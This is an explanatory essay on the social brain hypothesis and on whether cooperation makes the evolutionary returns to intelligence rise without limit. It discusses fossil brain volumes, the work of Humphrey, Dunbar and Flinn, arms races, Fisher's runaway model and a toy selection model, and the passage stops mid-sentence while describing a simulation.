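# The social brain hypothesis and whether cooperation makes returns to intelligence increase without limit

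## The social brain hypothesis and the growth of the human brain

The social brain hypothesis is that primates and some other animals evolved large brains mainly because of the demands of social life. Biologists and psychologists developed it between the 1950s and the 1990s as an alternative to the older view that large brains evolved because they helped animals find food, use tools and avoid danger. It has drawn most attention as an explanation for the size of the human brain, which is about three times as large as a great ape's.

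Some writers add a second claim, that among animals that cooperate, each gain in intelligence raises the reward for the next. On this view, intelligence keeps increasing, whereas traits such as speed or strength level off. One can reject this claim and still accept the first. In both, intelligence means the ability to learn, predict and solve new problems. Extinct species can't be tested for this ability, so most of the evidence concerns brain size, which is only a proxy for intelligence.

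### What the brain costs and how much it grew

The adult human brain makes up about 2 per cent of body weight and consumes about 20 per cent of a person's energy intake, according to *The Social Brain Hypothesis* (1998) by the evolutionary psychologist Robin Dunbar. Gram for gram, that is ten times the average for the whole body.

The human brain was once much smaller. Brain tissue rarely fossilises, but the inside of a skull gives a good estimate of brain volume. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* (2024) gives a volume of about 450 cubic centimetres for *Australopithecus*, an early hominin (a member of the human lineage after its split from that of chimpanzees), some three million years ago. This is close to the brain volume of a living great ape. The same paper gives roughly 1,350 to 1,500 cubic centimetres for *Homo sapiens* and the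 Neanderthals. For the species in between, *Correlates of Vocal Tract Evolution in Late Pliocene and Pleistocene Hominins* (2025) gives 500 to 750 cubic centimetres for *Homo habilis* and its near relatives, and 900 to 1,150 for all but the earliest populations of *Homo erectus*, a species that appeared about two million years ago.

Most of the human brain's growth came in the last two million years. *Quantum Leaps in Human Biocultural Evolution and the Relationship to Cranial Capacity* (2023), a re-evaluation of 193 fossils, found that cranial volumes stayed near 500 millilitres until then. They then rose, with long flat stretches, and have since fallen slightly. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* (2023) puts the peak at a mean of 1,499 millilitres, in late Paleolithic *Homo sapiens*.

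Growth on this scale needs explaining because a larger brain uses energy that could otherwise go to body growth, milk or a reserve of fat for the lean season. An animal's fitness is the number of surviving offspring it can expect to leave, and a heritable trait spreads when its carriers leave more offspring than their neighbours do. A slightly larger brain therefore lowers fitness unless it brings a benefit that makes up for the lost energy. The marginal fitness return of a trait is the number of expected offspring that a small increase in the trait adds, and its marginal cost is the number that the increase takes away. The selection gradient is the return minus the cost. The trait grows while the gradient is positive and stops growing when it reaches zero.

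Dunbar used this principle to set aside proposals that primate brains grew simply because bodies grew, or because mothers on a rich diet had energy to spare for the fetus. These accounts may correctly identify what an animal needs to grow a large brain, but they don't explain what it gains from having one. The energy argument also conflicts with the evidence, because mammals born in a well-developed state have brains at birth about twice as large, on average, as those of mammals born helpless, yet their metabolic rates are no higher.

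In *The social function of intellect* (1976), the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey argued that natural selection trims spare capacity, much as Henry Ford is said to have done with the Model T. Ford supposedly sent inspectors round the scrapyards of America to find out which parts of the car never failed. They reported that the kingpins always had years of life left, so he ordered worse kingpins. Humphrey reasoned that if apes and humans look cleverer than their lives require, the observer has probably missed something about their lives.

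### From Jolly's lemurs to Dunbar's groups

Until the 1980s, most researchers thought that intelligence was for dealing with the physical world and that complex societies were a by-product of intelligence. The primatologist Richard Byrne (2018), in *Machiavellian Intelligence retrospective*, traces the opposing view to 1953, when Michael Chance and Allan Mead, struck by the manoeuvring of male baboons, suggested that social challenges might select for greater intelligence.

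Alison Jolly reached a similar idea from fieldwork on ring-tailed lemurs in Madagascar. According to The Scientist's *Esteemed Primatologist Dies*, she proposed in a 1966 paper in *Science* that social behaviour had mattered as much to the development of intelligence as tool making and hunting. Her lemurs had a rich social life but, as Byrne puts it, seemed technically inept. This suggested that complex society was not a product of technical intelligence, and Jolly proposed that social life had instead led to general intelligence.

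Humphrey had not read Jolly when he wrote his own paper, and he credited her in a postscript. Part of his argument came from two months in the Virunga Mountains of Rwanda, where Dian Fossey, then the leading authority on gorillas, had invited him to her research station. The AI researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas recounts the visit in *Other Minds*, a chapter of his book *What Is Intelligence?*. Humphrey was struck by how easy the gorillas' lives were. Food was abundant, predators were few, and the animals did little but eat, sleep and play. Yet great apes in laboratories reasoned impressively, and he knew of no case in which a wild chimpanzee had fully used that ability on a practical problem.

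Humphrey granted that apes depend on a good deal of technique, but he argued that they acquire it through trial and error or by copying. His example was termite fishing, in which chimpanzees push a probe into a mound and draw out the insects that cling to it. Geza Teleki, a researcher who tried it, found no way to work out in advance which probe to use or where to put it, and learned best by mimicking an experienced chimpanzee. Humphrey distinguished this kind of learning, which relies on the future resembling the past, from what he called creative intellect, the ability to infer what will follow from a new combination of events. He thought practical life calls mostly for the first, and that an animal solving practical problems need not be very clever "before the returns on superior intellect become vanishingly small".

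Humphrey described looking into the bare cages of a colony of rhesus monkeys near Cambridge and worrying that the animals had nothing to occupy their minds. Then he noticed that they had each other. An infant was pestering its mother, two adolescents were play-fighting, and a female was trying to sidle up to a male who was grooming another. Unlike a termite mound, a companion reacts to what one does and may change its aims in response. Humphrey compared social life to chess, where a player has to look ahead along a branching tree of moves and replies, and stored knowledge alone is not enough to win.

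He then argued that apes and humans depend on knowledge that the young can acquire only in a stable community, over a long childhood and among experienced elders. Such a community includes dependants, rivals and kin of all ages, who quarrel over food and mates but need the group to stay together. He concluded that "the chief role of creative intellect" is "to hold society together".

Humphrey himself said that his hypothesis had little evidence behind it. It predicted that more social species would be more intelligent, but there was no agreed measure of sociality or intelligence, and he could already name two species that might not fit: wolves, which have complex societies but perhaps too little intelligence, and orangutans, which have simple societies but perhaps too much. His premise that apes live easy lives now looks doubtful too. Byrne points out that technical skill sets great apes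 apart from monkeys. Apes learn long sequences of hand movements for preparing food, using each hand and even separate fingers for different jobs, but their groups are no larger than those of many monkeys.

Byrne and his colleague Andrew Whiten gave the idea its first popular name in their book *Machiavellian Intelligence* (1988), which reprinted the early papers alongside new field studies. The name came from the primatologist Frans de Waal, who had used Machiavelli's maxims to explain how chimpanzees choose their allies. It caught on before the hypothesis was clearly defined. In the opening chapter of *Machiavellian Intelligence II* (1997), Byrne and Whiten admitted that the first book had contained no single clear definition of its hypothesis, which they called "a banner for a cluster of hypotheses".

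Dunbar quantified the idea. In *Neocortex size as a constraint on group size in primates* (1992), he reported that group size rises with the relative size of the neocortex, the outer layer of the brain that handles much of reasoning, but found no such link for his ecological measures. Other researchers have disputed the result ever since. In *Co-evolution of neocortex size, group size and language in humans* (1993), he extended the relationship to humans and estimated a natural group size of about 148 people, with a margin of error from 100 to 231. Monkeys and apes maintain their alliances by grooming, which would take up an intolerable share of the day in a group that size. Dunbar suggested that language evolved as a less time-consuming substitute, and reported that about 60 per cent of the conversation in one sample was gossip about relationships and personal experiences. By 1998 he had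 noted a preference for the name "social brain hypothesis", which is now the usual one.

### Rivalry and cooperation

The word "Machiavellian" suggests scheming, and one version of the hypothesis does rest on rivalry. *Evolution of the social brain* (1997), a chapter by Robert Barton and Dunbar, describes a "spiralling arms race" in which social competitors develop ever more sophisticated strategies. Byrne and Whiten had collected examples of such strategies. In one, a young monkey that wants the food an adult is monopolising screams as if under attack. Its high-ranking mother rushes over and drives the adult off, leaving the food to the youngster.

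The other version emphasises cooperation, which includes keeping alliances, sharing work, teaching and learning. Humphrey leaned this way, though he thought each animal gains both from preserving its group and from outmanoeuvring the others in it. He also gave a role to sympathy, the tendency to make another's goals partly one's own. Byrne insists that his own hypothesis always covered friendship, reconciliation and mutual aid as much as deceit. Old World monkeys groom unrelated companions who later help them in fights, and when two valuable friends quarrel, one of them soon makes peace. Such behaviour is still ultimately selfish, since it evolves because it helps the animal or its kin.

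Competition and cooperation are hard to separate in real groups, because animals in a coalition cooperate in order to compete. But if the whole group becomes cleverer, an animal that benefits from outwitting its neighbours loses its advantage, whereas cleverer neighbours may help an animal that benefits from working with them.

### Explanations outside social life

Several other pressures could have favoured larger brains, alone or together with social ones.

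- **Diet:** fruit is patchier and shorter-lived than leaves, so animals that live on it need a better memory to find it.
- **Range:** an animal that travels over more ground needs a larger mental map.
- **Foraging skill:** nuts, termites and other hidden foods reward animals that can work out how to extract them.
- **Tools:** making and using implements rewards planning and control of the hands.
- **Hunting and cooking:** meat and cooked food supply more energy, which makes a large brain easier to afford.
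- **Climate:** drier, more open country, or repeated swings between wet and dry, favoured hominins that could change their habits quickly.

Dunbar objected that the foraging explanations fit particular species too closely. Termite fishing may help to explain chimpanzees' large brains, but even primates that live on leaves have larger brains than other mammals do. The objection is weaker against explanations meant only for hominins. Some of the rival explanations also answer different questions. Cooking may explain how hominins got enough energy for a large brain, and social life may explain what they used it for, so both could be right. Social and foraging skills also overlap. A young ape that learns to open a nut by watching its mother, for example, is using a social skill to solve a physical problem.

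### Theory of mind, and the trouble with measuring brains

Many accounts of the social brain give a central place to theory of mind, the ability to represent what others know, want and believe. In the classic test, from 1985, a child watches a doll, Sally, put a marble in a basket and leave. A second doll, Anne, moves the marble to a box. Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks where she will look. The right answer is the basket, because Sally does not know about the move, but children usually get this wrong until between two and a half and four years old. The order of theory of mind is the number of nested levels, so "she thinks that he knows" is one order higher than "he knows". Agüera y Arcas observes that readers of *Jane Eyre* regularly handle four, five or six levels.

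Much of animal social life may not depend on the ability to think about another's thoughts. Byrne argues that most of it needs only good perception and memory, to recognise individuals, remember their ranks and alliances, and keep track of who has helped whom. Even most deception in monkeys could come from rapid learning. For example, a youngster that once screamed by chance and got food may simply scream again. If so, social life could have selected for larger brains long before any animal began to think about another's thoughts.

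Brain size is also an imperfect measure of intelligence because large animals have large brains, partly to run their larger bodies. Researchers therefore often use relative brain size, which compares an animal's brain with what one would expect for its body weight. Byrne thinks this measures the wrong thing. If two species have the same relative brain size but very different body weights, the heavier one has far more neurons above the expected number. If the power of a brain depends on how many working parts it has, as with a computer, absolute numbers are a better guide to ability. Relative size is a better guide to how much of a burden the brain is on the body. Body weight can also evolve quickly while the brain changes little, so a species that has recently become smaller has a larger relative brain size than its ancestors even if it has no more neurons.

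Brain volume does not distinguish the tissue used for thinking from the tissue used for vision, balance and regulating the body, or show how the tissue is organised. *Homo floresiensis*, a hominin about a metre tall that lived on the island of Flores until some 50,000 years ago, made sophisticated tools even though its brain was only around 430 cubic centimetres, slightly smaller than that of *Australopithecus*.

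### The further claim

Humphrey had already suggested in his paper that intelligence might drive its own increase. He wrote that once a society is complex enough, an animal's intellectual adversaries are members of its own breeding population. If cleverness brings social success, and therefore more offspring, any heritable improvement spreads and the next generation faces cleverer adversaries. He called this a ratchet and compared it to a self-winding watch.

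He also expected it to stop. He thought the brain might reach a physical limit, but that intelligence was more likely to become a burden because settling social arguments would take too much time. He pointed out that an animal that socialises all morning has to be at least twice as productive in the afternoon. By the same arithmetic, an animal that spends three quarters of its day socialising has to be four times as productive in the rest.

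Agüera y Arcas describes a stronger feedback. An individual with a slightly larger brain keeps track of more relationships and leaves more descendants. Those descendants are harder to predict, so everyone around them needs a larger brain. The mental load also rises steeply with the number of companions. Someone with twenty classmates has twenty relationships to follow, but each classmate also has relationships with the other nineteen and with the observer, which adds 400 more. He calls the result a "social intelligence explosion", meaning a rise in brain volume that is rapid by evolutionary standards.

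Such an account is attractive because it fits a trait that kept growing. In *Through Time and Across Traits*, the archaeologists Miki Ben‐Dor and Ran Barkai (2026) argue that continued change requires a problem that grows as the animals respond to it, because selection stops changing a trait once it is good enough to handle a problem of fixed size. Their candidate explanations include the social brain hypothesis, the growth of culture, and their own proposal, a decline in the size of the prey available to hominins.

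Companions may become harder to predict with every generation while predicting them a little better yields fewer and fewer extra offspring. The brain would then stop growing even though the social problem kept getting harder. For intelligence to increase without limit, its marginal fitness return must hold steady or rise as the whole population becomes more intelligent, and must stay above the fitness lost to growing and maintaining the additional brain tissue.

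## What it means for returns to intelligence to keep rising

Agüera y Arcas makes the feedback argument in several places, with differences in wording that matter. He begins with what an individual gains from understanding others, which in *Other Minds* includes finding a mate, building coalitions, getting help with children, and avoiding fights or being on the winning side of them. He adds that people who are good at reading other minds live longer, on average, and leave more descendants. If the skill is partly heritable, natural selection will favour it.

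His feedback loop, in which better predictors are also harder to predict, requires the animals to belong to one species. In *What is Intelligence?* (2025), a talk to the Long Now Foundation, Agüera y Arcas said that members of a species share their genes, so whatever makes one animal a better predictor can spread to its companions. He called this "a kind of friendly arms race", though he acknowledged that the friendliness varies, since companions also compete for mates and prestige.

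In the same talk, he described a second loop that runs through the group. A bigger brain lets an animal live in a larger troop, and a larger troop has greater collective intelligence, "which then forces the brain once again to get bigger". This is his strongest wording about brains, but he gives no argument for the last step, and it needs one. If a troop solves problems well as a group, each member might need less brain. His evidence is Dunbar's correlation between neocortex size and group size, which would look the same if large groups had selected for large brains once and the process had then stopped.

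Group selection also plays a part. *Other Minds* suggests that groups whose members have slightly bigger brains and more social skill can grow larger and so tend to outcompete their neighbours, and that some extinct hominins may have lost out this way.

In an earlier talk, which Antikythera put online as *What Is Intelligence?*, he made the contrast with practical life sharper, saying that brains grew "because we are trying to out-predict each other", whereas finding food or hiding from a predator does not take much intelligence. But his own book describes some animals in which hunting evidently does reward intelligence. *Portia*, a jumping spider about a centimetre long, hunts other spiders by plucking false signals on their webs, and may take a detour of up to an hour, losing sight of its prey on the way. Octopuses are clever and almost entirely solitary, and he suggests that their intelligence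 evolved together with flexible hunting and the lack of armour.

None of this implies that intelligence grows forever. In the caption to his chart of hominin brain size, Agüera y Arcas notes the recent fall and tentatively links it to the division of labour. His boldest statement about acceleration, in the book's last chapter, *Evolutionary Transition*, is about the major evolutionary transitions, in which things that used to reproduce separately combine into a larger whole, as single cells did when they formed animals. The biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry counted eight in 1995. Agüera y Arcas argues that the transitions come faster and faster, because better predictors are better learners, and better learners more readily combine into "an even more capable learner". That sequence covers billions of years and passes from one kind of organism to another, so it could keep accelerating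 even if the brain of every species reached a limit.

In the same chapter he rejects unlimited growth, writing that to a biologist it "makes little sense" that anything measurable in a living system could increase for ever. Exponential growth usually speeds up, becomes roughly linear, then slows, and the quantity levels off, falls back or oscillates. His main example is the human population, which grew exponentially for ten thousand years and which he expects to peak this century. The claim that intelligence is the one trait without a limit is therefore stronger than his.

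### Four claims in one phrase

People who say that the returns to intelligence keep rising may mean any of four things:

- A slightly more intelligent animal leaves more offspring than its neighbours do, before one subtracts the cost.
- The same small improvement adds more offspring when the population as a whole is more intelligent.
- This gain rises faster than the cost of the improvement.
- The gain goes on rising faster than the cost however intelligent the population becomes.

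Only the last of these means "without limit". The benefits that Agüera y Arcas lists show at most that the return to intelligence is positive, as the return to thick fur is in a cold climate. To show that the return rises with a population's average intelligence, researchers would have to compare populations and find that the same improvement brings more offspring in the more intelligent one. A correlation between social skill and family size within a single population can't show this. Comparing the benefit of an improvement with its disadvantages is harder still, since both must be expressed in expected offspring, and a claim about every possible level of intelligence also covers populations that have never existed.

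An arms race does not by itself make returns rise. Suppose an animal's success depends only on how much cleverer it is than its average companion. Being one unit ahead is then worth the same among dull companions as among brilliant ones. Each generation is more intelligent than the last, because animals no cleverer than their ancestors fall behind, but the fitness gained from one more unit of intelligence stays the same. Intelligence stops rising when the fitness lost by adding another unit equals that gain. If the loss were constant and smaller than the gain, intelligence would keep increasing forever without any rise in returns.

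### An illustration with invented numbers

A toy example shows how far apart the four claims are. The numbers are an illustration and describe no real species. Let z be the average intelligence of a population, in arbitrary units above its starting level, and let the selection gradient be

b(1 + mz) − cz.

The first term is the marginal fitness return. It starts at b, and m is the boost that each unit of average intelligence gives it through cooperation. The second term is the marginal fitness loss, which rises as brains get bigger. In this example, b is 0.1 and c is 0.02.

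Without any boost (m = 0), the return stays at 0.1 while the cost rises by 0.02 per unit of z, so growth stops when they are equal at z = 5. With m = 0.1, the return rises by 0.01 per unit. The gap closes half as fast, and growth stops at z = 10. Returns to intelligence rise throughout, but the population still reaches a limit. With m = 0.3, the return rises by 0.03 per unit and the cost never reaches it, so growth continues. The threshold is m = 0.2, where the return and the cost rise at the same rate, so the gradient stays at 0.1 and intelligence increases at a steady pace.

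The cases also differ in speed. Suppose the average rises by the gradient each generation. With m = 0.1, the average takes 69 generations to reach 5, halfway to its limit, and rises more slowly each generation. With m = 0.3, its rise speeds up, and it reaches 10 after about 70 generations and 30 after about 140.

The case in which growth never stops depends on the assumption that marginal cost rises linearly. If it rises as 0.002z² instead of cz, each further unit costs disproportionately more, and growth with m = 0.3 stops near 17.8.

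| Boost from cooperation (m) | Growth stops at, if marginal cost is 0.02z | Growth stops at, if marginal cost is 0.002z² |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | about 7.1 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.3 | never | about 17.8 |

The steeper cost rule gives lower costs than the other rule up to z = 10, so intelligence at first rises faster in the population where it will eventually stop rising than in the one where it never will. In the first population, the selection gradient more than doubles, from 0.10 at the start to about 0.21 at z = 7.5, and then shrinks. A biologist who watched only the early part would see intelligence rising at an increasing rate but could not tell whether the rise had a limit. The same problem applies to any fossil record of accelerating brain growth.

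The benefit side can also impose a limit. Suppose the cost is again a straight line, but the boost from clever companions tapers off, so that mz becomes 0.3z/(1 + 0.1z), which never exceeds 3. The return then keeps rising with z towards a ceiling of 0.4, but growth stops near z = 13.7. In a 2006 simulation of social competition by Sergey Gavrilets and Aaron Vose, an explosive phase also gives way to saturation.

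In the toy example b and m are fixed, but Humphrey thought the benefit of social life depends on where a species lives. He argued that a complex society takes so much time that it can be worthwhile only where better technique greatly increases what an animal gets for its work. He thought better technique would gain an animal little in the open sea, and called dolphins and whales a possible and unexplained exception. Chimpanzees at Gombe in Tanzania share several foods with baboons, and he wondered how much of their technical advantage over the baboons they lose by socialising. They become much less sociable in a year of poor harvest, and he guessed that they don't have the time. He thought the savanna, by contrast, gave human ancestors "new and continuing dividends" for technical knowledge. If he was right, the boost can be large in one habitat and close to nothing in another, and a change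 of climate could end a runaway long before the drawbacks of greater intelligence would have.

### Other races within a species

Intelligence, which has to keep up with other minds, is usually contrasted with traits that serve a task of fixed size. Humphrey illustrated the limit on such tasks with the O-level, an exam English pupils used to take at about sixteen: "Even Einstein could not get better than 100% at O-level." Similarly, once a burrow is dry or a coat is warm enough, improving it further brings almost no benefit.

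Running speed, the favourite example of a trait that levels off, doesn't fit this description very well. Queller and Strassmann (2018), in *Evolutionary Conflict*, observe that cheetahs are far faster than they would need to be if impalas hadn't evolved to escape them. Molluscs have thicker shells than they would need without enemies. Newts make more poison where the garter snakes that eat them have evolved resistance to it. In each case the task gets harder as the animal gets better at it, as is supposed to happen with intelligence.

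The standard account of such contests is *Arms races between and within species* (1979), by the biologists Richard Dawkins and John Krebs. An adaptation in one lineage changes the selection on another, which evolves a counter-adaptation, and if this goes back and forth the result may be an "unstable runaway escalation". The two sides need not be under equal pressure. Dawkins and Krebs called one such imbalance the life-dinner principle, after a fable of Aesop's in which the rabbit is running for its life and the fox only for its dinner (passage quoted in Wiktionary, *life-dinner principle*).

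Dawkins and Krebs classified arms races by whether the opponents belong to the same species and whether they are doing the same thing, as two rival stags are, or different things, like a cuckoo and the bird whose nest it uses. They doubted that different species often have arms races in which both do the same thing, because competing species tend to diverge instead. Members of one species have less room to diverge when they want the same mates. Competition in intelligence between companions is therefore closest to their example of male rivals. They thought escalation between such males might help explain why many lineages evolve larger bodies, and even why some die out.

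They also considered how arms races end. One side may drive the other to extinction. One may reach its optimum and prevent the other from reaching its own. Both may settle at a point where neither gains by changing, as flowers and bees seem to have done. Or the race may go round in cycles without settling, so that the traits keep changing but don't increase indefinitely.

Trees show how competition within a species can reach a limit. A tall trunk is useful in a forest mainly because it lifts the leaves above those of neighbouring trees. If every tree were half as tall, each would get about as much light and need much less wood. But a single short tree would stand in the shade, so they all grow tall. They stop because a taller trunk takes more wood and water is harder to raise to the top. George Koch and colleagues, who studied the tallest redwoods in California, estimated in 2004 that no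 tree could grow beyond about 130 metres.

Antlers are similar, because a stag needs a larger pair than his rival's, however large those are. The extinct giant deer had antlers more than three metres across. Deer regrow their antlers every year, and a male that puts too much into them has less left for the winter. Queller and Strassmann point out that even winners use up resources on weapons and defences and lose other opportunities.

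They connect these races with the Red Queen, the Lewis Carroll character who has to keep running to stay in the same place. Leigh Van Valen introduced the image into biology in 1973 to explain why species seem to go extinct at a steady background rate. Biologists now use it for rapid evolution that is driven by conflict and brings little net improvement. If a troop competes for a fixed amount of food and a fixed number of mates, doubling everyone's intelligence leaves the average share unchanged, but each member needs more food to sustain a larger brain.

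Rivalry over prediction has another weakness as a source of rising returns, because the best response to a clever opponent may not be cleverness. In *Other Minds*, Agüera y Arcas names three ways to stay unpredictable: behave at random, learn things that others can't see, or model the opponent's model of oneself. Behaving at random is by far the easiest. Cockroaches startled by a puff of air run off in one of several preferred directions, chosen at random, so a cleverer predator gains nothing by studying the cockroach. Where a little randomness protects an animal this well, the return on predicting it is limited. Randomness works less well in a friendship or an alliance, because an animal that acts at random is a poor partner.

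### Fisher's runaway process

Ornaments are an even closer parallel, since biologists have a theory in which their growth feeds on itself. The statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher described it in *The Genetical Theory of Natural Selection* (1930). Suppose that males with slightly longer tails fly better, and that some females prefer them. These females have sons with longer tails and daughters who share the preference, so the genes for both come to occur together. As the preference spreads, a long tail becomes an advantage in mating, besides any help in flying. Females who choose long-tailed males then have sons whom other females choose, which spreads the preference further. Fisher concluded that the ornament would grow exponentially, at a rate proportional to the size it had already reached.

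In 1981 the geneticist Russell Lande turned this into a mathematical model, and a simplified version takes only a few lines. Let t be the average tail length beyond what is best for survival, and p the average strength of the preference. A longer tail gains ap in mating and loses kt in survival, where a and k are constants, so the selection gradient on the tail is

s = ap − kt.

In each generation the tail changes by Gs, where G is the heritable variation in tails. The preference changes by Bs, where B measures how strongly the genes for preference and tail are associated. The gradient therefore changes by (aB − kG)s. If aB is larger than kG, a positive gradient grows every generation, and the tail lengthens faster and faster. If aB is smaller, the gradient shrinks to zero and the tail settles at some length.

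The toy example for intelligence has the same form. The gradient changes each generation by (bm − c) times its own size, and the runaway happens if bm is larger than c. A peacock's train and a social brain can thus follow the same equation, but no one expects trains to grow forever. Fisher expected the process to stop once the males' losses in survival balanced their gains in mating. In some later models, the runaway never starts if being choosy even slightly reduces females' fitness.

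Biologists disagree about whether Fisher's process produced most real ornaments. Queller and Strassmann think the excess is easiest to explain as a contest between males' somewhat deceptive displays and females' growing resistance to them. On either account, a trait can speed up its own evolution without involving intelligence or being useful for anything but mating. Proponents of unlimited returns therefore need to identify a property that intelligence has and tails, trunks and antlers lack.

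### What might set intelligence apart

One possible reason returns to intelligence might keep rising is that intelligence has many uses. Antlers help in fights and displays, but an animal can use the ability to learn and predict to find food, avoid enemies, choose allies and raise young. When further improvement no longer helps with one of these, it may still help with another.

The structure of the cortex gives some support to this. According to *Other Minds*, its basic circuit is much the same from region to region. In one experiment, researchers rerouted the optic nerves of baby ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing. The animals learned to see, and the tissue developed a less tidy version of the patterned map found in a normal visual cortex. Agüera y Arcas suggests that evolution could enlarge such a brain just by adding copies of the same unit. This would help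 explain how brains could grow quickly once selection favoured larger ones. But each copy needs energy, and a general-purpose cortex raises the return to intelligence without making it rise further as companions become cleverer. If an animal has ten uses for intelligence and the return from each has a ceiling, the total has a ceiling too, so the argument needs new uses to keep appearing.

Returns to intelligence might keep rising if knowledge accumulates across generations. A stag sheds his antlers every year and his sons have to grow their own, but a technique can outlive the animal that discovered it. Octopuses learn well throughout their lives, but they die too soon to raise their young, so each generation has to begin again. Where knowledge does build up, a good learner has more to learn, and its intelligence may benefit it more than it benefited its ancestors.

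The stock of knowledge can also reduce the need for individual intelligence. Humphrey suggested that subsistence technology, instead of requiring intelligence, "may actually become a substitute for it", because an ape that can copy a good method does not have to invent one. He thought that the chimpanzees of Gombe, with their richer technical culture, might need less individual inventiveness than the baboons next to them. Modern people also rely on knowledge they do not have themselves. Agüera y Arcas cites a 2006 study in which most subjects could not correctly draw where the frame, pedals and chain of a bicycle go, and even owners and frequent cyclists failed. In the toy example, culture can make m negative. A society may then become far more capable while selection for individual intelligence weakens, which would fit Agüera y Arcas's explanation for the recent fall in brain size.

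Proponents stress gains from joint work more than any other candidate. The Berkman Klein Center's *What Is Intelligence?*, which announced a Harvard lecture by Agüera y Arcas, attributes "intelligence explosions" in highly social animals to cooperation. In 2026 he, James Evans and Benjamin Bratton applied a similar argument to artificial intelligence. At the lecture, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Artificial intelligence may not be artificial* (2025), he said that individual humans "are not very smart" but that together they can transplant organs and go to the moon. Cooperation differs from the other races because it can increase the amount there is to divide. Two animals that understand each other can bring down prey that neither could catch alone, whereas two tall trees can't add their heights together and a stag gains nothing when his rival's antlers grow.

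But the moon landing is an achievement of a whole society, while selection acts on differences in how many offspring individuals leave. Suppose ten hunters share all their meat equally, and one is clever enough to bring in an extra ten kilograms. Each hunter, including him, gets one extra kilogram. If his companions also become cleverer, everyone eats better, but he still gets only a tenth of the extra meat from his own next improvement. Cooperation has raised the whole band's fitness without changing the marginal return on intelligence.

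For the return to intelligence to rise, the same improvement has to be worth more to an animal when its companions are more intelligent. For example, the ability to follow a complicated plan might help a hunter little among companions who never make one, but a great deal among companions who do. The partners also have to differ. Agüera y Arcas observes in *Other Minds* that a partner whom the others can predict perfectly adds nothing to the group's thinking, because cognitive cooperation depends on each member having something that the rest lack. A group of equally brilliant animals that all knew the same things would gain little from thinking together.

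## Competition: outwitting members of one's own species

A clever rival is a problem even if it knows nothing useful. The evolutionary biologist Richard Alexander based an account of human intelligence on this idea in two essays from 1989 and 1990. He proposed that human ancestors became so good at coping with predators, hunger and weather that they became "their own principal hostile force of nature", meaning that other humans were now the main pressure on the evolution of their minds. *Ecological dominance, social competition, and coalitionary arms races* (Flinn, Geary and Ward, 2005) turned his proposal into a model with predictions about the fossil record.

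### Ecological dominance

Alexander called the starting condition ecological dominance. As Flinn and colleagues interpret the term, a species is ecologically dominant to the extent that selection on it comes from its own members and no longer from outside forces. A species can be common or successful without meeting this condition. The vine kudzu thrives, but outside forces still shape it most, and lions have few predators but can still go hungry.

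According to this argument, tools, weapons and perhaps fire protect hominins from predators and bring in more food. As fewer die from outside causes, the population grows, and an individual's success depends more on getting a good share of the food and mates. Allies often decide who gets what, so individuals benefit from judging whom to trust, predicting what rivals will do and mentally rehearsing possible responses. Those who do this well leave more offspring, so the next generation faces cleverer rivals. These abilities also help with hunting and toolmaking, which makes the species even more dominant.

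Flinn and colleagues had to explain why this happened to hominins in particular, since hominin groups were probably no larger than those of other apes. They argued that hominin coalitions were unusually complicated, because allies could change sides and whole groups could join forces or fight one another. Alexander (2022) held that humans are the only species to combine intense competition between groups with intense cooperation within them.

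Flinn and colleagues also argue that this race lacks the constraints that slow other races. For example, a male guppy with a larger, brighter tail attracts more females but also more predators. Hunting parties stay fairly small because each extra hunter adds less than the last. But small foraging groups can join larger alliances against a common rival, and a better organised group should find it easier to feed and defend itself. Flinn and colleagues therefore see "no inherent limits" on the complexity of hominin social life.

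Even without these brakes, others remain. A larger brain still needs more food and makes birth more dangerous, even where predators are rare. Dominance also has a maximum. Once outside forces cause hardly any of the differences in how many offspring individuals leave, rivals can't become much more important. Flinn and colleagues trace the runaway to success depending on relative ability, which can keep intelligence rising even if the reward for it does not rise.

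Their model makes predictions that its competitors don't. Dominance should appear before brain growth or along with it. Selection for intelligence should be strongest in rich environments with many people, whereas accounts based on climate or hardship predict that it should be strongest where life is hardest. Flinn and colleagues date a marked rise in dominance to about 1.8 million years ago, when *Homo erectus* appeared. Jaws and teeth became smaller, which points to better food. Hominins also used tools more regularly and spread from Africa as far as Georgia and Java. Brains grew at about the same time. But Flinn and colleagues concede that the link between diet and early brain growth also fits the view that better hunting and foraging drove the change.

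In *Runaway Social Selection in Human Evolution*, Crespi, Flinn and Summers (2022) extend the model from rivalry to social life as a whole. They use "runaway" both for arms races within a species and for pairs of traits that reinforce each other, as a preference and an ornament do in Fisher's process. They list six settings in which this could happen: direct contests, the choice of allies, the choice of mates, infants' appeals for care, the learning of culture, and competition between groups. They say that conflict between groups favours larger and more cooperative groups, but that a larger group also has more internal quarrels and divides the gains of winning among more people.

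Crespi and his colleagues come closer than most to claiming that growth has no limit. They write that responses to social selection can proceed "virtually without limit, being constrained only by human neural computing power". That constraint matters because the disagreement is about whether this power can keep growing. They accept that the high energy demands of neural tissue may limit brain size, but argue that the brain's organisation, which they liken to software, can become more complex indefinitely.

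A better strategy may need no more brain tissue, just as a chess player can learn a stronger opening without growing a larger brain. But strategies take time to learn and take up memory. If rivals can learn them too, any advantage soon disappears. And if social skill can increase without brain growth, a fossil record of growing brains is weaker evidence for a race in social skill. Crespi and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that the theory lacks empirical support for the specific processes it proposes. They suggest testing each link in small-scale societies, for example by checking whether differences in social skill affect how many descendants people leave.

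### Gavrilets and Vose's simulation

Gavrilets and Vose made the best-known attempt to model the rivalry argument mathematically in *The dynamics of Machiavellian intelligence* (2006). They simulated populations of 50 to 150 individuals, about the size of a hominin social group, in which males compete for mates using strategies they learn from one another.

Each individual inherits two traits. Learning ability, on a scale from 0 to 1, determines how easily it picks up a strategy. Cerebral capacity determines roughly how many strategies it can hold, up to a maximum of 16, 32 or 64, depending on the run. Both traits start at zero, which represents the ancestral brain. Increasing either trait lowers a child's chance of surviving to adulthood, because larger brains use more energy and make birth more dangerous.

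Males occasionally invent strategies and occasionally forget them. More helpful strategies tend to be harder to learn. A male learns a strategy faster if he has more learning ability, if the strategy is simple, and if many others already use it. He learns more slowly as his brain fills up.

When two males compete, each gets a score equal to the total value of the strategies he knows. The chance of winning depends only on the difference between their scores, so a strategy that both know helps neither. Males who win more contests father more children. Females pass on the same genes but do not compete. Gavrilets and Vose justify this simplification by saying that competition for mates is usually much weaker among females.

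They ran 243 combinations of settings 40 times each, for about 30,000 generations. The typical run had three phases:

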